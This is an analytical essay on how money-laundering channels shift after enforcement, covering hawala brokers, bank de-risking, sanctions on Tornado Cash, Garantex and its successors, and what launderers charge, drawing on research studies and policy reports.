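The American authorities froze only about $1.1 million, roughly six days' worth of the $65 million a year in remittances from the United States that the Treasury said it had disrupted. Abdullahi Farah, who ran one of the Minneapolis offices, lost access to about $298,000 of his customers' money. Many of them did not believe him when he said the government had taken it. The sanctions office removed him from its list in August 2002, and he got the money back.

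### When banks drop remittance firms

A bank can close a remittance firm's account even if no one has accused the firm of helping terrorists. Lowery and Ramachandran, in *Unintended Consequences of Anti–Money Laundering Policies for Poor Countries*, describe "de-risking", in which banks stop serving whole categories of customers instead of judging each one. They argue that this may be rational for an individual bank, because some customers bring in too little revenue to cover the cost of complying with anti-laundering rules.

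According to the 9/11 Commission, Farah's business sent about $200,000 a month and earned only about $1,200 from it, so a bank could not have charged him much. By September 2001, bank employees had prepared hundreds of suspicious activity reports about Somali transfers from Minneapolis. A bank could easily spend more on monitoring a firm like his than it earned from the account.

A remittance firm that loses its bank account may keep its customers. If it stays open, it can settle with couriers or goods, or use an account in someone else's name. Under the Commission's definition, a firm that switches to couriers and goods has become a hawala. Migrants still hand their wages to the same person at the same counter, but the bank no longer records the firm's bulk transfers.

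This kind of displacement changes only how transfers are settled, but it leaves the authorities knowing less about them. Lowery and Ramachandran warn that anti-money-laundering policies may sometimes defeat their own purpose by making financial flows less transparent. The authorities lose the most information in places like Somalia, where remittance firms had no local banks to fall back on.

### Wages, fees and exchange rates

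Migrants' moves between banks and hawala brokers are easier to explain, because many migrants are looking for the best price. Of the 22 countries that told FATF why hawala exists, 20 mentioned cheaper transfers and 18 mentioned speed. Only 10 mentioned moving or hiding criminal proceeds, and FATF noted that some of the answers rested on perceptions.

Some countries reported that brokers charge a quarter to a half of what banks charge. If a bank charges $20 to send $300, a broker would charge $5 to $10, saving the migrant 3 to 5 per cent of the amount sent. The saving depends on the route. Brokers compete best where banks and large remittance firms find it difficult, expensive or risky to operate, and elsewhere they may not be cheaper.

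The exchange rate can matter more than the fee. Banks have to use the official rate, and some countries also tax currency exchange. If the official rate is 100 rupees to the dollar and brokers pay 110, a migrant who sends $300 can get his family 30,000 rupees through a bank or 33,000 through a broker. This 10 per cent gain is a strong reason to use a broker, even for someone whose bank would not question the transfer.

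In principle, a crackdown on brokers tests the same relationship in reverse, since official remittances should rise if migrants return to the banks. But official remittances alone are a poor measure of what a crackdown like Pakistan's 2023 action against informal dealers achieved, because they can also rise for other reasons. If the official exchange rate moves closer to the brokers' rate, migrants have a reason to return to the banks even without a crackdown. Official remittances can also grow because more people work abroad or their wages rise.

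The two main explanations are hard to separate because raids can narrow the gap between the exchange rates. The most convincing evidence that enforcement had an effect would be a rise in bank transfers while brokers still offered a clearly better rate. Even that would mainly be evidence about wages. A trafficker whose broker has closed is unlikely to take his cash to a bank, so official remittances could rise sharply while his money moved to couriers or trade.

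Licensing brokers is another way to make transfers visible. In a FATF survey, most countries that allowed licensed hawala said legalisation had helped to expand remittances through legal channels, but in most of these countries relatively few brokers had registered. Both findings could be true if the registered brokers were large, but the survey did not measure how much money had moved.

FATF could not quantify the informal sector either. Only 8 of 21 countries gave any information about the scale of their unregulated hawala, and the few estimates of its share of the remittance market ranged from 10 to 50 per cent. With such an uncertain baseline, a country could not easily detect even a large shift of illicit money into hawala.

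### Signs of growth in 2025 and 2026

Dutch officials have recently reported an increase in underground banking, which includes hawala. Liebregts, Meijer and colleagues (2025), in *Underground banking in relation to organised crime in the Netherlands*, link the increase to stricter anti-laundering controls and to the decline of cash in everyday life. They explain the second link with a stated assumption that large amounts of cash stand out more when most people pay by card.

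Only the first of these causes involves tightening. If most of the growth comes from Dutch shoppers' preference for cards, the brokers would have gained customers even under the old rules. Liebregts and colleagues studied how the networks operate, using 25 interviews and nine police files about crimes committed between 2015 and 2022, and did not try to separate the two causes. The police had been concentrating on drug crime, so the files probably overstate its share of the brokers' business.

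The international evidence covers more countries but gives little information about amounts. FATF (2026) collected evidence from more than 50 jurisdictions, and more than 80 per cent of the reporting jurisdictions named underground banking and hawala among the main channels or techniques of professional launderers. Moonstone's *Underground banking becomes 'money laundering as a service'* (2026) adds that nearly 90 per cent reported having such systems in their territory. Each jurisdiction counts once in these percentages whether its brokers launder €5 million or €5 billion, and neither percentage shows where the money would otherwise have gone.

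Pressure on banks may not explain all the growth. If displaced criminals were crowding into a fixed number of brokers, fees should rise, but FATF reports that the new professional networks offer lower commissions. This suggests that brokers have become more numerous or more efficient, and they may be attracting criminals who could still have used another channel. Liebregts and colleagues similarly note that Chinese networks can charge very little because they have customers moving money in both directions.

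Technology is making the brokers more efficient. Nearly 70 per cent of respondents told FATF that hawala networks were adopting new tools, including encrypted messaging, payment apps and stablecoins. Messaging apps mainly speed up the arrangements, but stablecoins could have a larger effect because brokers who settle with them don't need a bank to accept their lump-sum transfers.

### What limits hawala

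A broker can pay out only the cash he has. If the Lahore broker has 5 million rupees in his safe, he can make 50 payments of 100,000 rupees before he needs cash from new local customers or a settlement from New York. Ordinary remittances already drain his cash, because migrants send much more money home than their families send back.

Drug money creates a similar imbalance because cash piles up where the drugs are sold. According to FATF's 2013 report, controllers look for other people who need money in those places, such as importers dodging tax or businesses avoiding currency controls. In a British example, a Pakistani manufacturer buys a £1 million machine in Europe and declares half the price to reduce his import tax. The controller pays the supplier the full price from money he holds in Britain and recovers it through his associates in Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates.

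Hawala's capacity to move drug money depends partly on how many other people want to move money secretly in the opposite direction. If a country relaxed its currency controls, it might reduce that capacity, because fewer honest businesses would need a hawala broker.

Brokers also have to trust each other with large unpaid debts. Liebregts and colleagues found that trust and reputation held the Dutch networks together, and that family or ethnic ties often helped. Customers usually had no such ties to their broker, but they generally needed a personal introduction. The need for an introduction keeps out strangers more than established criminals, who are likely to know someone who can provide one. Arrests may not remove brokers for long, since some in the Dutch files had returned to the business after a conviction.

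Hawala routes are also limited. According to the 9/11 Commission's staff, a sender in Canada might need one broker for one part of Pakistan and a different broker for another. The Central Bank of the UAE says legitimate hawala serves migrant communities and places with wars, economic crises or weak banks. Such a network is very useful for delivering cash to a village in Afghanistan but much less useful for paying a German factory that accepts only bank transfers.

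Criminal networks can get money to the German factory by adding a company with a bank account. All nine Dutch police files involved business structures to some extent, and one advantage of these structures was that brokers could use them to turn cash into bank deposits. The network then has to get past the bank's checks again, with invoices that explain where the company's money came from.

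## Sanctions and seizures in cryptocurrency

Most cryptocurrencies record every payment on a public ledger, unlike hawala brokers, who keep their books private. When a government sanctions a cryptocurrency service, researchers can therefore see users leave and sometimes where they go next. They usually can't identify the users, so it is hard to tell thieves from people who only want privacy.

### What a public ledger can show

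Each entry on a ledger such as Ethereum's records a sending address, a receiving address, an amount and a time. An address works like an account number, except that anyone can create any number of them without giving a name. Researchers identify some addresses with labels, which are lists of addresses known to belong to an exchange, a thief or some other party. Suppose a trafficker sends money to a sanctioned exchange in May and to its rival in June. If both exchanges' addresses have labels, a researcher can see the switch directly, which was impossible with Colombian bank deposits or San Diego customs declarations.

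Address labels cover only part of the traffic. Wu and Bear (2026), in *Crypto privacy after sanctions*, found that even before the US government sanctioned Tornado Cash, a mixer that runs mainly on Ethereum, about 76 per cent of its depositors had received their money from unlabelled addresses.

Researchers can partly fill the gaps by guessing which addresses share an owner. In *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy*, Wang, Chaliasos and colleagues assumed that two addresses belonged to one person if one had paid into a mixer, the other had taken money out, and the two had paid each other directly. This is a sensible rule, but it could also link two friends who used the same mixer and once paid each other.

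Money often cannot be traced further once it reaches a company that keeps its own books. An ordinary exchange pools its customers' coins, so the blockchain shows a deposit but not which later withdrawal belongs to the same customer. In *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools*, Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025) cite unrecorded swaps through such companies as one reason the true displacement from Tornado Cash remains unknown.

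Chainalysis, Elliptic and other firms that sell tracing publish many of the best-known estimates, using their own address labels. Outsiders usually can't check these labels, and the firms benefit commercially if crime looks serious and tracing looks effective. Academic counts of a mixer's deposits and withdrawals are easier to trust because anyone can repeat them from the public ledger.

### How Tornado Cash hides money

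Tornado Cash launched in 2019 as a set of smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. Its developers gave up the ability to change them in 2020. A user pays a fixed amount into a pool, such as 1 ETH (one ether, Ethereum's currency), and keeps a secret code. Later the user proves mathematically that they hold a valid code, without revealing which deposit it came from, and the program pays 1 ETH to a new address. There are four ether pools, for deposits of 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 ETH. All deposits in a pool are the same size, so the amount can't be used to match a withdrawal to a deposit either.

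A user's anonymity in a pool depends on the other users. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024) explains that if a pool contains only one person's deposit, everyone knows whose money comes out, but if 1,000 people have each deposited 1 ETH, the chance that a withdrawal belongs to any one of them is one in a thousand.

The more money a thief puts through a mixer, the more deposits from other users it takes to hide it. Suppose a thief makes 500 deposits of 100 ETH in a pool where other people also have 500. An investigator who attributes a withdrawal to the thief has an even chance of being right. If the other users then take out 400 of their deposits, the thief owns 500 of the remaining 600, and the investigator has five chances in six of being right. Sanctions that scare away honest users can therefore make the mixer less useful to thieves, even if no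 thief obeys them.

Tornado Cash also offered less anonymity than its deposit count suggested. On the day of the sanctions it reported 51,286 deposits in its 1 ETH pool, including many that had long since been withdrawn. Wang and colleagues instead counted depositors and linked addresses through careless behaviour, such as using the same address to deposit and withdraw. This reduced the apparent number of people a user could hide among by 27 per cent on average.

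### The sanctions of August 2022

In March 2022 thieves took $625 million from the Ronin Bridge, a service for moving cryptocurrency between blockchains, and sent hundreds of millions of dollars of it through the mixer Tornado Cash. On 8 August the US Treasury banned Americans from dealing with Tornado Cash, which it said people had used to launder more than $7 billion. Dutch police arrested a developer within days. The mixer's main websites went offline and some exchanges began blocking its users, but anyone with enough technical knowledge could still use its programs.

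The $7 billion may be close to everything that had ever gone through the mixer. Wang and colleagues counted deposits of 3.54 million ETH by October 2022, worth $4.7 billion at that month's price, though ether had been worth much more in 2021. They matched only 5.5 per cent of these deposits to addresses on public lists of thieves and scammers, a minimum because many thieves are never listed. Wu and Bear cite an estimate published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that about 70 per cent of the mixer's volume was not illicit.

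All four studies found that use fell sharply, but they measured the fall in different ways.

| Study | Period and network | Measure | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | To October 2022, Ethereum | Daily deposits | 83% |
| Brownworth and colleagues | January 2020 to December 2023, Ethereum | Average weekly transactions | 72% |
| Cristodaro and colleagues | January 2020 to June 2025, three blockchains | Weekly transactions, within a month | Over 90% |
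| Wu and Bear | 2020 to 2025, Ethereum | Daily transactions on the main version | 97% |

The highest figures probably reflect the first shock, measured against a busy period. Cristodaro and colleagues write that Ethereum averaged more than 3,800 deposits a week before the sanctions. At that rate, the mixer would have reached the total in their table, about 202,000 Ethereum deposits from its launch to June 2025, in about a year, so the figure looks more like a peak than an average.

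The lasting fall in weekly deposits was closer to 70 per cent. Brownworth and colleagues put the average before the sanctions at 1,184 a week. Subtracting Wang and colleagues' October 2022 count from the later total leaves about 48,000 deposits over the next 142 weeks, or roughly 340 a week.

Some of this decline might have happened anyway, since mixer use had peaked in April 2022, and no study had a similar unsanctioned mixer as a control. Still, activity fell so abruptly in the week of 8 August that the sanctions must have caused much of the decline. They also affected services that the Treasury had not named. Wu and Bear found that average daily transactions across all Ethereum privacy protocols were 48 per cent lower during the sanctions than before. This looks like diffusion of benefits, but only to the extent that the users who left were criminals.

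The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list in March 2025, after a federal appeals court ruled that programs nobody can change are not property under sanctions law. Cristodaro and colleagues found little sign by June that users were returning, which suggests that fear of the sanctions was not the only thing keeping them away. But three months is a short test, and one of the founders was still awaiting trial. In August a jury convicted him of running an unlicensed money-transmitting business but could not agree on more serious laundering charges. The small number of users may also have deterred people, because a user who returns early gets less privacy than one who waits for others to go first.

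### Whether the pools grew or shrank

The number of transactions can fall while the amount of money in the pools rises, if people deposit money and leave it there. The studies seem to contradict each other on whether the amount rose. Brownworth and colleagues report that most pools grew after the sanctions. Cristodaro and colleagues report that the pools lost over two-thirds of their value within 18 months and continued to shrink in 2025. Wu and Bear report persistent net inflows and a growing total.

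Two of the studies list deposits and withdrawals for each pool, so the balances on two dates are easy to calculate.

| Pool | Balance on 1 October 2022, from Wang and colleagues' counts | Balance on 19 June 2025, from Cristodaro and colleagues' counts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 ETH | 379 ETH | 414 ETH |
| 1 ETH | 2,684 ETH | 2,944 ETH |
| 10 ETH | 10,100 ETH | 15,310 ETH |
| 100 ETH | 74,800 ETH | 129,400 ETH |
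| Total | About 88,000 ETH | About 148,000 ETH |

The pools held more than 200,000 ETH before the sanctions. On 8 August alone, 230 addresses withdrew 48,900 ETH. The balance fell by more than half in under eight weeks, but the pools had regained roughly half of that loss by June 2025. This pattern fits Wu and Bear's account of inflows, apart from the first weeks, but not the continuous decline that Cristodaro and colleagues describe. If the pools had dropped below 70,000 ETH by early 2024 and kept shrinking, they could not have held 148,000 ETH a year later.

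The growth that Brownworth and colleagues found depends on their baseline and their unit. They compared the average balance after the sanctions with the average since January 2020, when the mixer was new and its pools were small. By this measure, three of the four pools grew, but the 100 ETH pool, which holds most of the money, shrank. The four changes add up to a fall of about 2,000 ETH.

The pools can hold more money without having more users. About nine-tenths of the growth between the two dates in the table came from the 100 ETH pool, which grew by 546 deposits. A few thieves waiting to withdraw could have made all of them, and their deposits would give an honest new user less anonymity than deposits from 546 different people.

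### Who left and who stayed

The estimate that 70 per cent of the mixer's volume was lawful allows a rough check on who left. Suppose 70 of every 100 transactions were lawful and 30 were not. A fall of 72 per cent leaves 28, which is about what would remain if every lawful user had gone and nearly every criminal had stayed. A fall of 90 per cent leaves 10, so at least two-thirds of the criminal transactions must have stopped as well. The lasting fall of about 70 per cent is therefore compatible with almost no effect on criminals, although it would also fit a mixture in which both groups shrank. (The 70 per cent refers to value and the falls to numbers of transactions, so this is only approximate.)

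Wu and Bear compared where depositors got their money before and after the sanctions. The share funded from centralised exchanges, which check their customers' identities, fell from about 14 per cent to under 3 per cent, while the share funded from unlabelled addresses rose from 76 to 95 per cent. More depositors also used wallets less than a day old. Wu and Bear conclude that legitimate users left and criminals adapted.

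Brownworth and colleagues report that the mixer attracted about 297 new deposit addresses a week before the sanctions and about 70 afterwards. If Wu and Bear's percentages apply to these addresses, exchange-funded ones fell from about 42 a week to 2 and unlabelled ones from about 226 to 67, so the higher unlabelled share would not mean that shadowy users multiplied.

A missing label also does not show that a depositor is a criminal. Once exchanges began blocking payments to the mixer, customers who still wanted to use it had to move their money through an address of their own first. The source would then appear unlabelled on the ledger, even though the person was the same. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in withdrawals, where more than 85 per cent of the ether withdrawn after the sanctions went through an intermediate address before reaching an exchange or a trading platform.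 Only 75 of the 487 addresses that deposited in the weeks after the sanctions had used the mixer before, but some of the others may have belonged to earlier users.

The evidence on thieves is mixed. Wu and Bear cite a 2025 preprint that found attackers still used Tornado Cash in 78 per cent of security incidents on Ethereum. They also write that the most sophisticated criminals had largely abandoned mixers by 2025. By their account, these criminals first moved to other mixers, which the authorities then sanctioned or seized, and later to bridges and decentralised exchanges. Both claims could be true, since a count of incidents gives a $50,000 theft the same weight as a $500 million one. But their source for the second is a 2024 Chainalysis report, which can't show what criminals were doing in 2025.

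Some users also seem to have tried a direct substitute. Typhoon.Network, a small mixer on another blockchain, had almost no activity in July 2022 and slightly more in August. Wang and colleagues think people seeking privacy had probably switched to it. The amounts were tiny, as one would expect if a mixer with few users can't hide much.

### Railgun and screened privacy

The main beneficiary was Railgun, a privacy protocol running since July 2021. In May 2023 it began checking deposits against lists of addresses linked to thefts, scams and sanctions, and rejecting money from those addresses. Its users can later show an exchange that their funds passed the check without revealing their other transactions. Privacy Pools, which launched in March 2025, accepts all deposits but makes users prove on withdrawal that their money came from a clean group of deposits.

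Wu and Bear found that Railgun's share of transactions rose from 13 per cent in 2022 to about 70 per cent in 2025, compared with 25 per cent for Tornado Cash and 5 per cent for Privacy Pools. In a shrinking market, Railgun's share could have risen even if most users stopped using such services altogether.

The study's figures allow a rough estimate of how much mixing was displaced. For every 100 daily mixing transactions on Ethereum before the sanctions, there were 52 afterward. Based on the shares above, Railgun's transactions rose from 13 to about 36, while those of all other services combined fell from 87 to about 16. Railgun's gain of 23 is about a third of the others' loss of 71.

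That calculation covers only Ethereum's main network. By 2025, cheaper networks built on it carried nearly half of all mixer transactions. If the 52 remaining transactions were just over half the total, people were mixing about as often as before, and the displaced share was close to 100 per cent. Both results combine figures from different dates, and low fees encourage people to make more, smaller transactions, so the true share could lie anywhere between them.

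Most of this is probably displacement of lawful users. Someone with stolen money has little reason to choose a service that checks for it, unless the theft is too recent to be on the lists. Some of Railgun's growth was also unrelated to sanctions. Its use jumped in October 2025 after the Ethereum Foundation built it into a set of tools for private wallets.

### Garantex and its replacement

Garantex was an exchange that converted roubles into cryptocurrency and back. It started in Estonia in 2019 but in practice operated from Moscow's business district. According to The Insider's *Sanctioned Russia-linked crypto exchange Grinex says over $10 million stolen in cyberattack*, it processed $96 billion in transactions, at least $1.3 billion of them linked to crime.

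The US Treasury sanctioned Garantex in 2022, the same year as Tornado Cash, but it stayed in business for another three years. Its Russian customers had less to fear from American law than many Tornado Cash users did. They also wanted to exchange roubles, which a company can do without the many other users a mixer needs to hide where funds came from.

In March 2025 the United States, Germany and Finland seized Garantex's domains, froze more than $26 million and charged two of its executives. One of them, Aleksej Besciokov, was later detained in India and died in custody. Soon after the seizure, customers and money began moving to Grinex, a new exchange registered in Kyrgyzstan. The Insider's *EU sanctions A7 cryptocurrency network and Russian banking executive* reports that the two exchanges shared infrastructure, and Transparency International Russia concluded that former Garantex executives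 had set up Grinex and several other services.

Grinex did not have to build everything from nothing, because a payments company called A7 already had a stablecoin tied to the rouble, A7A5. The state-owned Promsvyazbank (PSB) and Ilan Shor, a fugitive Moldovan oligarch, founded A7 in late 2024. A Russian company pays roubles into PSB, receives tokens and sends them to a supplier abroad, who exchanges them on Grinex for a dollar stablecoin. CVJ.CH's *A7A5* dates the token to January 2025, two months before the seizure. The early date doesn't prove that anyone created the token for Garantex's customers, since Russian importers needed a way to pay suppliers in any case.

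The British government estimated that $9.3 billion of A7A5 had moved through one exchange in four months, or about $2.3 billion a month, compared with Garantex's average of roughly $1.4 billion a month over its life. This suggests that the new route had enough capacity to replace Garantex, but the volumes don't measure how much of Garantex's business moved there, because traders can pass the same tokens back and forth and some of A7A5's users were probably importers who had never used Garantex.

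In August 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned Grinex, A7, the token's issuer and several people connected with them. Britain and the European Union imposed their own sanctions. Grinex kept operating until April 2026, when it suspended business after losing customers' money in what it called a cyberattack. Estimates of the loss range from just over $10 million to $15 million. The exchange blamed foreign intelligence services, but LB.ua's *Криптобіржа Grinex повязана з РФ зупинила роботу через кібератаку* (2026) reports that there was no independent confirmation of this claim. Realtid's *Rysslands hemliga betalsystem omsätter mer än Swish, trots sanktionerna* mentions suspicions that the attack was a cover for insider fraud.

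Sources disagree on whether A7A5 survived. In July 2026 Elliptic reported that the token's trading volume had fallen by 96 per cent since July 2025 and that nobody was issuing new tokens. Two weeks later PSB's chairman, Pyotr Fradkov, claimed that turnover since the launch had reached almost $140 billion, with up to 2,000 payments a day.

Fradkov's figure is a running total, which can't fall, so it is compatible with a recent collapse. But 24 Канал's *Санкційна петля затягнулася* (2026) puts turnover in the first year at more than $100 billion, which would leave nearly $40 billion for the following six months or so. On those figures the monthly rate fell by about a quarter, far less than 96 per cent. The most likely explanation is that Elliptic measured trading on the open market, while the total includes transfers among a few insiders. Realtid reports that another tracing firm, Crystal Intelligence,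 found a single wallet holding 94.5 per cent of the A7A5 on Tron, one of the token's two blockchains. The wallet dated from May 2026, soon after Grinex closed. This is good evidence that few outsiders still held the token, though it reveals little about who had used it earlier.

The 96 per cent also can't be attributed to sanctions alone, because Grinex, the main place to exchange A7A5 for other currencies, closed after a theft. If a foreign government carried out the theft, the closure was a harsher form of tightening. If insiders took the money, the sanctions may have contributed only by making the business less worth preserving.

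A7 is still expanding. It has opened an office in Nigeria and advertised jobs in Togo. The European Union added the head of the A7A5 project and PSB's chief to its sanctions list in July 2026. In October the US Treasury designated A7 a significant transnational criminal organisation and accused it of helping Iran evade sanctions as well. According to Meduza's *U.S. designates Russia-linked sanctions-evasion payment network A7 a ‘significant transnational criminal organization’* (2026), the designation allows the authorities to bar American financial institutions from transfers involving A7's "Sub-Agents", foreign shell companies. The Insider's *U.S. Treasury designates fugitive oligarch Ilan Shor’s Russia-linked A7 payment network* (2026) reports that FinCEN has proposed such a ban.

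This measure targets ordinary transfers, so the US authorities evidently believe that A7 uses shell companies as well as its own token. A fall in the token's trading could mean that customers stopped paying through A7 or that A7 paid their suppliers another way. In *A7A5*, a podcast from the British security think tank RUSI, Elliptic's founder discusses the token as one part of a much wider financial infrastructure.

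### Huione Guarantee

Huione Guarantee was a marketplace on the messaging app Telegram where scammers could hire launderers. It closed in May 2025 after Telegram removed its channels. Its parent, Huione Group, also ran payment businesses, and US authorities regarded the group as a critical node for laundering money stolen by North Korean hackers and Southeast Asian scam gangs, according to NASCUS's *Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) Updates*.

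FinCEN cut Huione Group off from American banks in October 2025. Eight months later, in *Definition of Huione Group a Financial Institution Operating Outside the United States* (2026), it proposed extending the ban to H-Pay Service and any "successor entity". The broader wording would presumably spare FinCEN from writing a new rule each time the business changes its name. Orrick's *Federal agencies take coordinated action to disrupt alleged scam network* (2026) reports that the Treasury at the same time sanctioned nine people and 26 entities linked to a scam network it had already targeted the previous October.

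The proposal suggests that officials expected the business to continue under other names. It is weaker evidence of displacement than the movement of customers from Garantex to Grinex, because a successor company may inherit the staff and offices but not most of the money. Still, a marketplace should be easier to replace than a mixer. A launderer who advertised on Huione Guarantee can post the same advertisement elsewhere, and he needs only enough customers to earn a living.

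### Speed, completeness and cost

In each case at least part of a replacement was available before the authorities acted against it.

| Tightened service | Measure | Replacement | Measure against the replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado Cash | US sanctions, August 2022 | Railgun, running since July 2021 | None |
| Garantex | Seizure, March 2025 | A7A5, from January 2025, and Grinex, from spring 2025 | US sanctions, August 2025 |
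| Huione Group | US banking ban, October 2025 | H-Pay, named by June 2026 | Proposed ban, June 2026 |

Grinex opened within weeks, but the US took about five months to sanction it, and it operated under those sanctions for another eight. A government that wanted to stop customers from settling in would have to act in the new exchange's first few weeks, when its link to the old one is hardest to prove.

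Replacement was probably most complete for Garantex, whose former managers could bring customers and technical systems with them. Nobody could do the same for Tornado Cash, because although copying the program costs almost nothing, the copy starts with no existing deposits to mix with new ones.

The burden on users is harder to measure. Brownworth and colleagues found that batches of transactions that included payments through the sanctioned mixer Tornado Cash earned fees 15 to 23 per cent lower than other batches. One might have expected higher fees, because Ethereum users can pay more to have their transactions processed sooner. Earlier research estimated the delays at a matter of seconds.

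But that easy access depended on very few firms. Companies called builders assemble most of Ethereum's transactions into batches. After a court upheld the sanctions in August 2023, builders responsible for 89 per cent of batches stopped including Tornado Cash payments. Titan Builder then handled nearly all the Tornado Cash payments that large builders still accepted. If it had stopped too, users would have had to rely on much smaller builders and probably wait longer.

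The largest visible cost to Grinex's customers was the theft of more than $10 million from their accounts. People who keep money on a sanctioned exchange have little prospect of compensation, so it would be rational for them to demand better exchange rates or hold smaller balances there. They also need someone willing to exchange their A7A5 for a currency they can spend. If traders demanded a 5 per cent discount to take the token, a Russian importer would need about $1.05 million of A7A5 to pay a $1 million invoice, although the payment would look normal on the ledger.

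## Which channels are costly to replace

An importer who switches from his bank to a rouble token may lose 5 per cent when he sells the token. He may also have to wait longer for the payment to arrive, or be unable to move as much money as before. A trafficker who loses a bank account has the same problems, and often has to hand his cash to somebody he doesn't know.

A channel is costly to replace if the best alternative leaves its user with much less spendable money. The fee is the easiest cost to measure, but often not the largest.

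### Price and capacity

Suppose a trafficking group takes in $1 million a month and sends it through three channels.

| Channel | Amount sent | Fee | Amount delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank accounts | $600,000 | 3% | $582,000 |
| Informal brokers | $300,000 | 10% | $270,000 |
| Couriers | $100,000 | 25% | $75,000 |
| Total | $1,000,000 | | $927,000 |

If the authorities close the bank accounts and the other channels are full, the group receives $345,000 a month. If the brokers can handle twice as much as before but charge 15 per cent on all of it, the group receives $585,000. In the second case, the closure costs the group $342,000 a month, only $51,000 of it in higher fees. The other $291,000 no longer arrives because the brokers can't handle another $300,000.

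If the brokers could take all the money that used to go through the banks, still at a 15 per cent fee, the group would receive $840,000, about 9 per cent less than it did originally. The brokers' limited capacity reduces what the group receives by more than the fivefold increase in the fee does.

Closing the courier channel instead would cost the group at most $75,000, or 8 per cent. It presumably pays 25 per cent only because the cheaper channels are full or don't reach some of its suppliers. The group can do without cash couriers far more easily than without its bank accounts, even though the couriers may look like the most criminal part of the operation.

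The group can still spend some of the cash that nobody will carry. Ferwerda (2026), in *The money laundering market*, points out that criminals can buy groceries with it without raising suspicion. Berry and Gundur (2024), in *Financial Risk Management Strategies of Illicit SMEs*, interviewed drug dealers in England and the United States, and argue that dealers spend a significant share of their proceeds on ordinary cash purchases. More deliberate laundering begins above certain sums and further up the supply chain. A street dealer might not notice that a bank had tightened its checks, but a group with an extra $300,000 in notes every month has more than it can spend on everyday purchases.

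### Losses, trust and a legal origin

A channel with a low fee can cost more than one with a higher fee if it often loses the money. A courier who charges 5 per cent and loses one load in ten delivers 85.5 per cent of the money on average. A broker who charges 12 per cent and covers any losses delivers 88 per cent every time.

The customer also has to trust the broker's promise, because he hands over his money first and can't sue if it disappears. He can't safely ask around for quotes either, because the people he asks might report him. Ferwerda argues that this difficulty of searching creates local monopolies, in which a launderer can charge a high price because his customer doesn't know anyone else.

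In the 1980s the Medellín cartel had so much trouble finding launderers that it accepted the services of undercover American agents. This mistake helped US investigators in Operation Polar Cap. Levi suggests that a shortage of professional launderers may limit how far organised criminals can expand in some places.

The shortage is probably worst for services that make money appear to have a legal origin. Ferwerda distinguishes a single laundering step, such as taking cash across a border, from a complete cycle, after which the money can no longer be traced to the crime. In one case, Italian drug sellers moved their cash to Germany and deposited it as the profits of a car wash. They could replace the driver quite easily, but a new car wash would need premises, a bank account and enough real customers to make the deposits believable.

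Ferwerda sees signs of competition among underground bankers and cryptocurrency launderers, who sell individual steps of the laundering process, but none among launderers who sell the complete cycle. He also cites a Dutch study of 198 people who helped to launder money, in which underground bankers and estate agents were essentially the only groups in contact with others in their own trade. Customers of an arrested underground banker may therefore get a referral to another one, while clients of an arrested accountant are less likely to get one.

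He may also lose leverage over the accountant that took years to acquire. A client who could ruin a professional by informing on him can sometimes demand later services cheaply or for free. A replacement would charge full price until the client could incriminate him too.

### What launderers charge

*Name Your Price* (Nazzari and Favarin, 2026) collected the commissions that professional launderers charged in 88 large American criminal cases between 2007 and 2024. The median commission was 8 per cent of the money. It was 7 per cent for the proceeds of drug trafficking and fraud, and 26 per cent for cybercrime. The 2025 preprint covered 90 cases and gave a median of 9 per cent, the figure Ferwerda cites.

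These percentages are hard to compare. The preprint's cybercrime median came from only nine cases. More importantly, it is often unclear from court records how much of the work a fee covered. Ferwerda suggests that drug money might need four steps at 7 per cent each, while a cybercriminal might pay once for everything. Four fees would take about 25 per cent of the drug money, so the apparent gap between 7 and 26 per cent could disappear.

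Laundering can also cost the criminal much more than the launderer's fee. If he sets up an American front company to pass off the money as profit, the company owes 21 per cent federal tax on it, on top of wages and rent.

Other figures come from people who investigate launderers. In *China in Our Backyard*, Mavrellis (2023) told a US congressional committee that Chinese networks charged traffickers much less than their competitors. *Flying Money, Hidden Threat* (Westmore, 2025), a SOC ACE Research Programme paper, gives similar but slightly lower figures.

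| Service | Reported fee | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Older brokers of drug money | 10–15% | Mavrellis; Westmore |
| Russian-speaking networks | 3–5% | Westmore |
| Chinese networks, charged to traffickers | 0–6% | Mavrellis |
| Chinese networks, charged to traffickers | 0–3% | Westmore |
| Unofficial routes out of China, charged to savers | Up to 25–30% | Westmore |

The agreement between the two sources gives only limited support to their figures. Mavrellis took hers from a former senior agent of the US Drug Enforcement Administration, who gave them at the launch of a report in 2022. Westmore calls the 10 to 15 per cent figure "commonly quoted" and warns that much of the writing on these networks suffers from "truth by repetition". The median of 7 per cent in the American drug cases lies between the two ranges. Chinese networks may already have been lowering prices, or older brokers may never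 have charged quite as much as people remember.

The price of laundering ought to be a good test of whether controls work. Ferwerda argues that criminals will pay a lot for laundering because large sums are almost worthless to them without it. By raising the price, tighter controls might make crime less profitable even if the amount laundered stayed the same. But he concludes that nobody knows whether decades of stricter rules have raised the price, and the most-discussed price change of the past decade is a fall.

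### How China's currency controls made laundering cheap

A Chinese citizen may convert only about $50,000 a year into foreign currency. China enforced its controls more strictly from 2016, after more than $600 billion was believed to have left the country during stock-market turmoil. People who wanted to move more than their allowance could buy the drug dollars that Chinese networks collect in American cities.

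Marketplace's *Underground banks in China are dominating global money laundering* gives the example of a wealthy mother in Shanghai who wants to buy her son a flat in New York. With invented prices, the exchange might work like this:

1. A cartel's courier gives a Chinese network $1 million in cash in Chicago.
2. The network's partner in Mexico pays pesos worth $980,000 into the cartel's account, almost at once.
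3. The mother pays renminbi worth $1.1 million into an account that the network controls in China.
4. Money mules deposit the cash in American banks, and the network makes $1 million available for the flat.
5. The partner in China sells the renminbi to an importer in Mexico who has to pay a Chinese factory. The importer pays in pesos, which the network can use for its next deal with the cartel.

The network collects $20,000 from the cartel and $100,000 from the mother. It could launder the cartel's money for free and still have $100,000 for mules, losses and profit. A traditional broker who serves only the cartel has to live on the cartel's fee.

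If the mother paid 25 per cent, the network could buy the cartel's cash for more than its face value and still make a profit. Neither Mavrellis nor Westmore reports that traffickers receive such a premium. Most Chinese customers therefore probably pay well below 25 per cent, or the networks lose a lot of money to confiscation and the cost of handling so many accounts.

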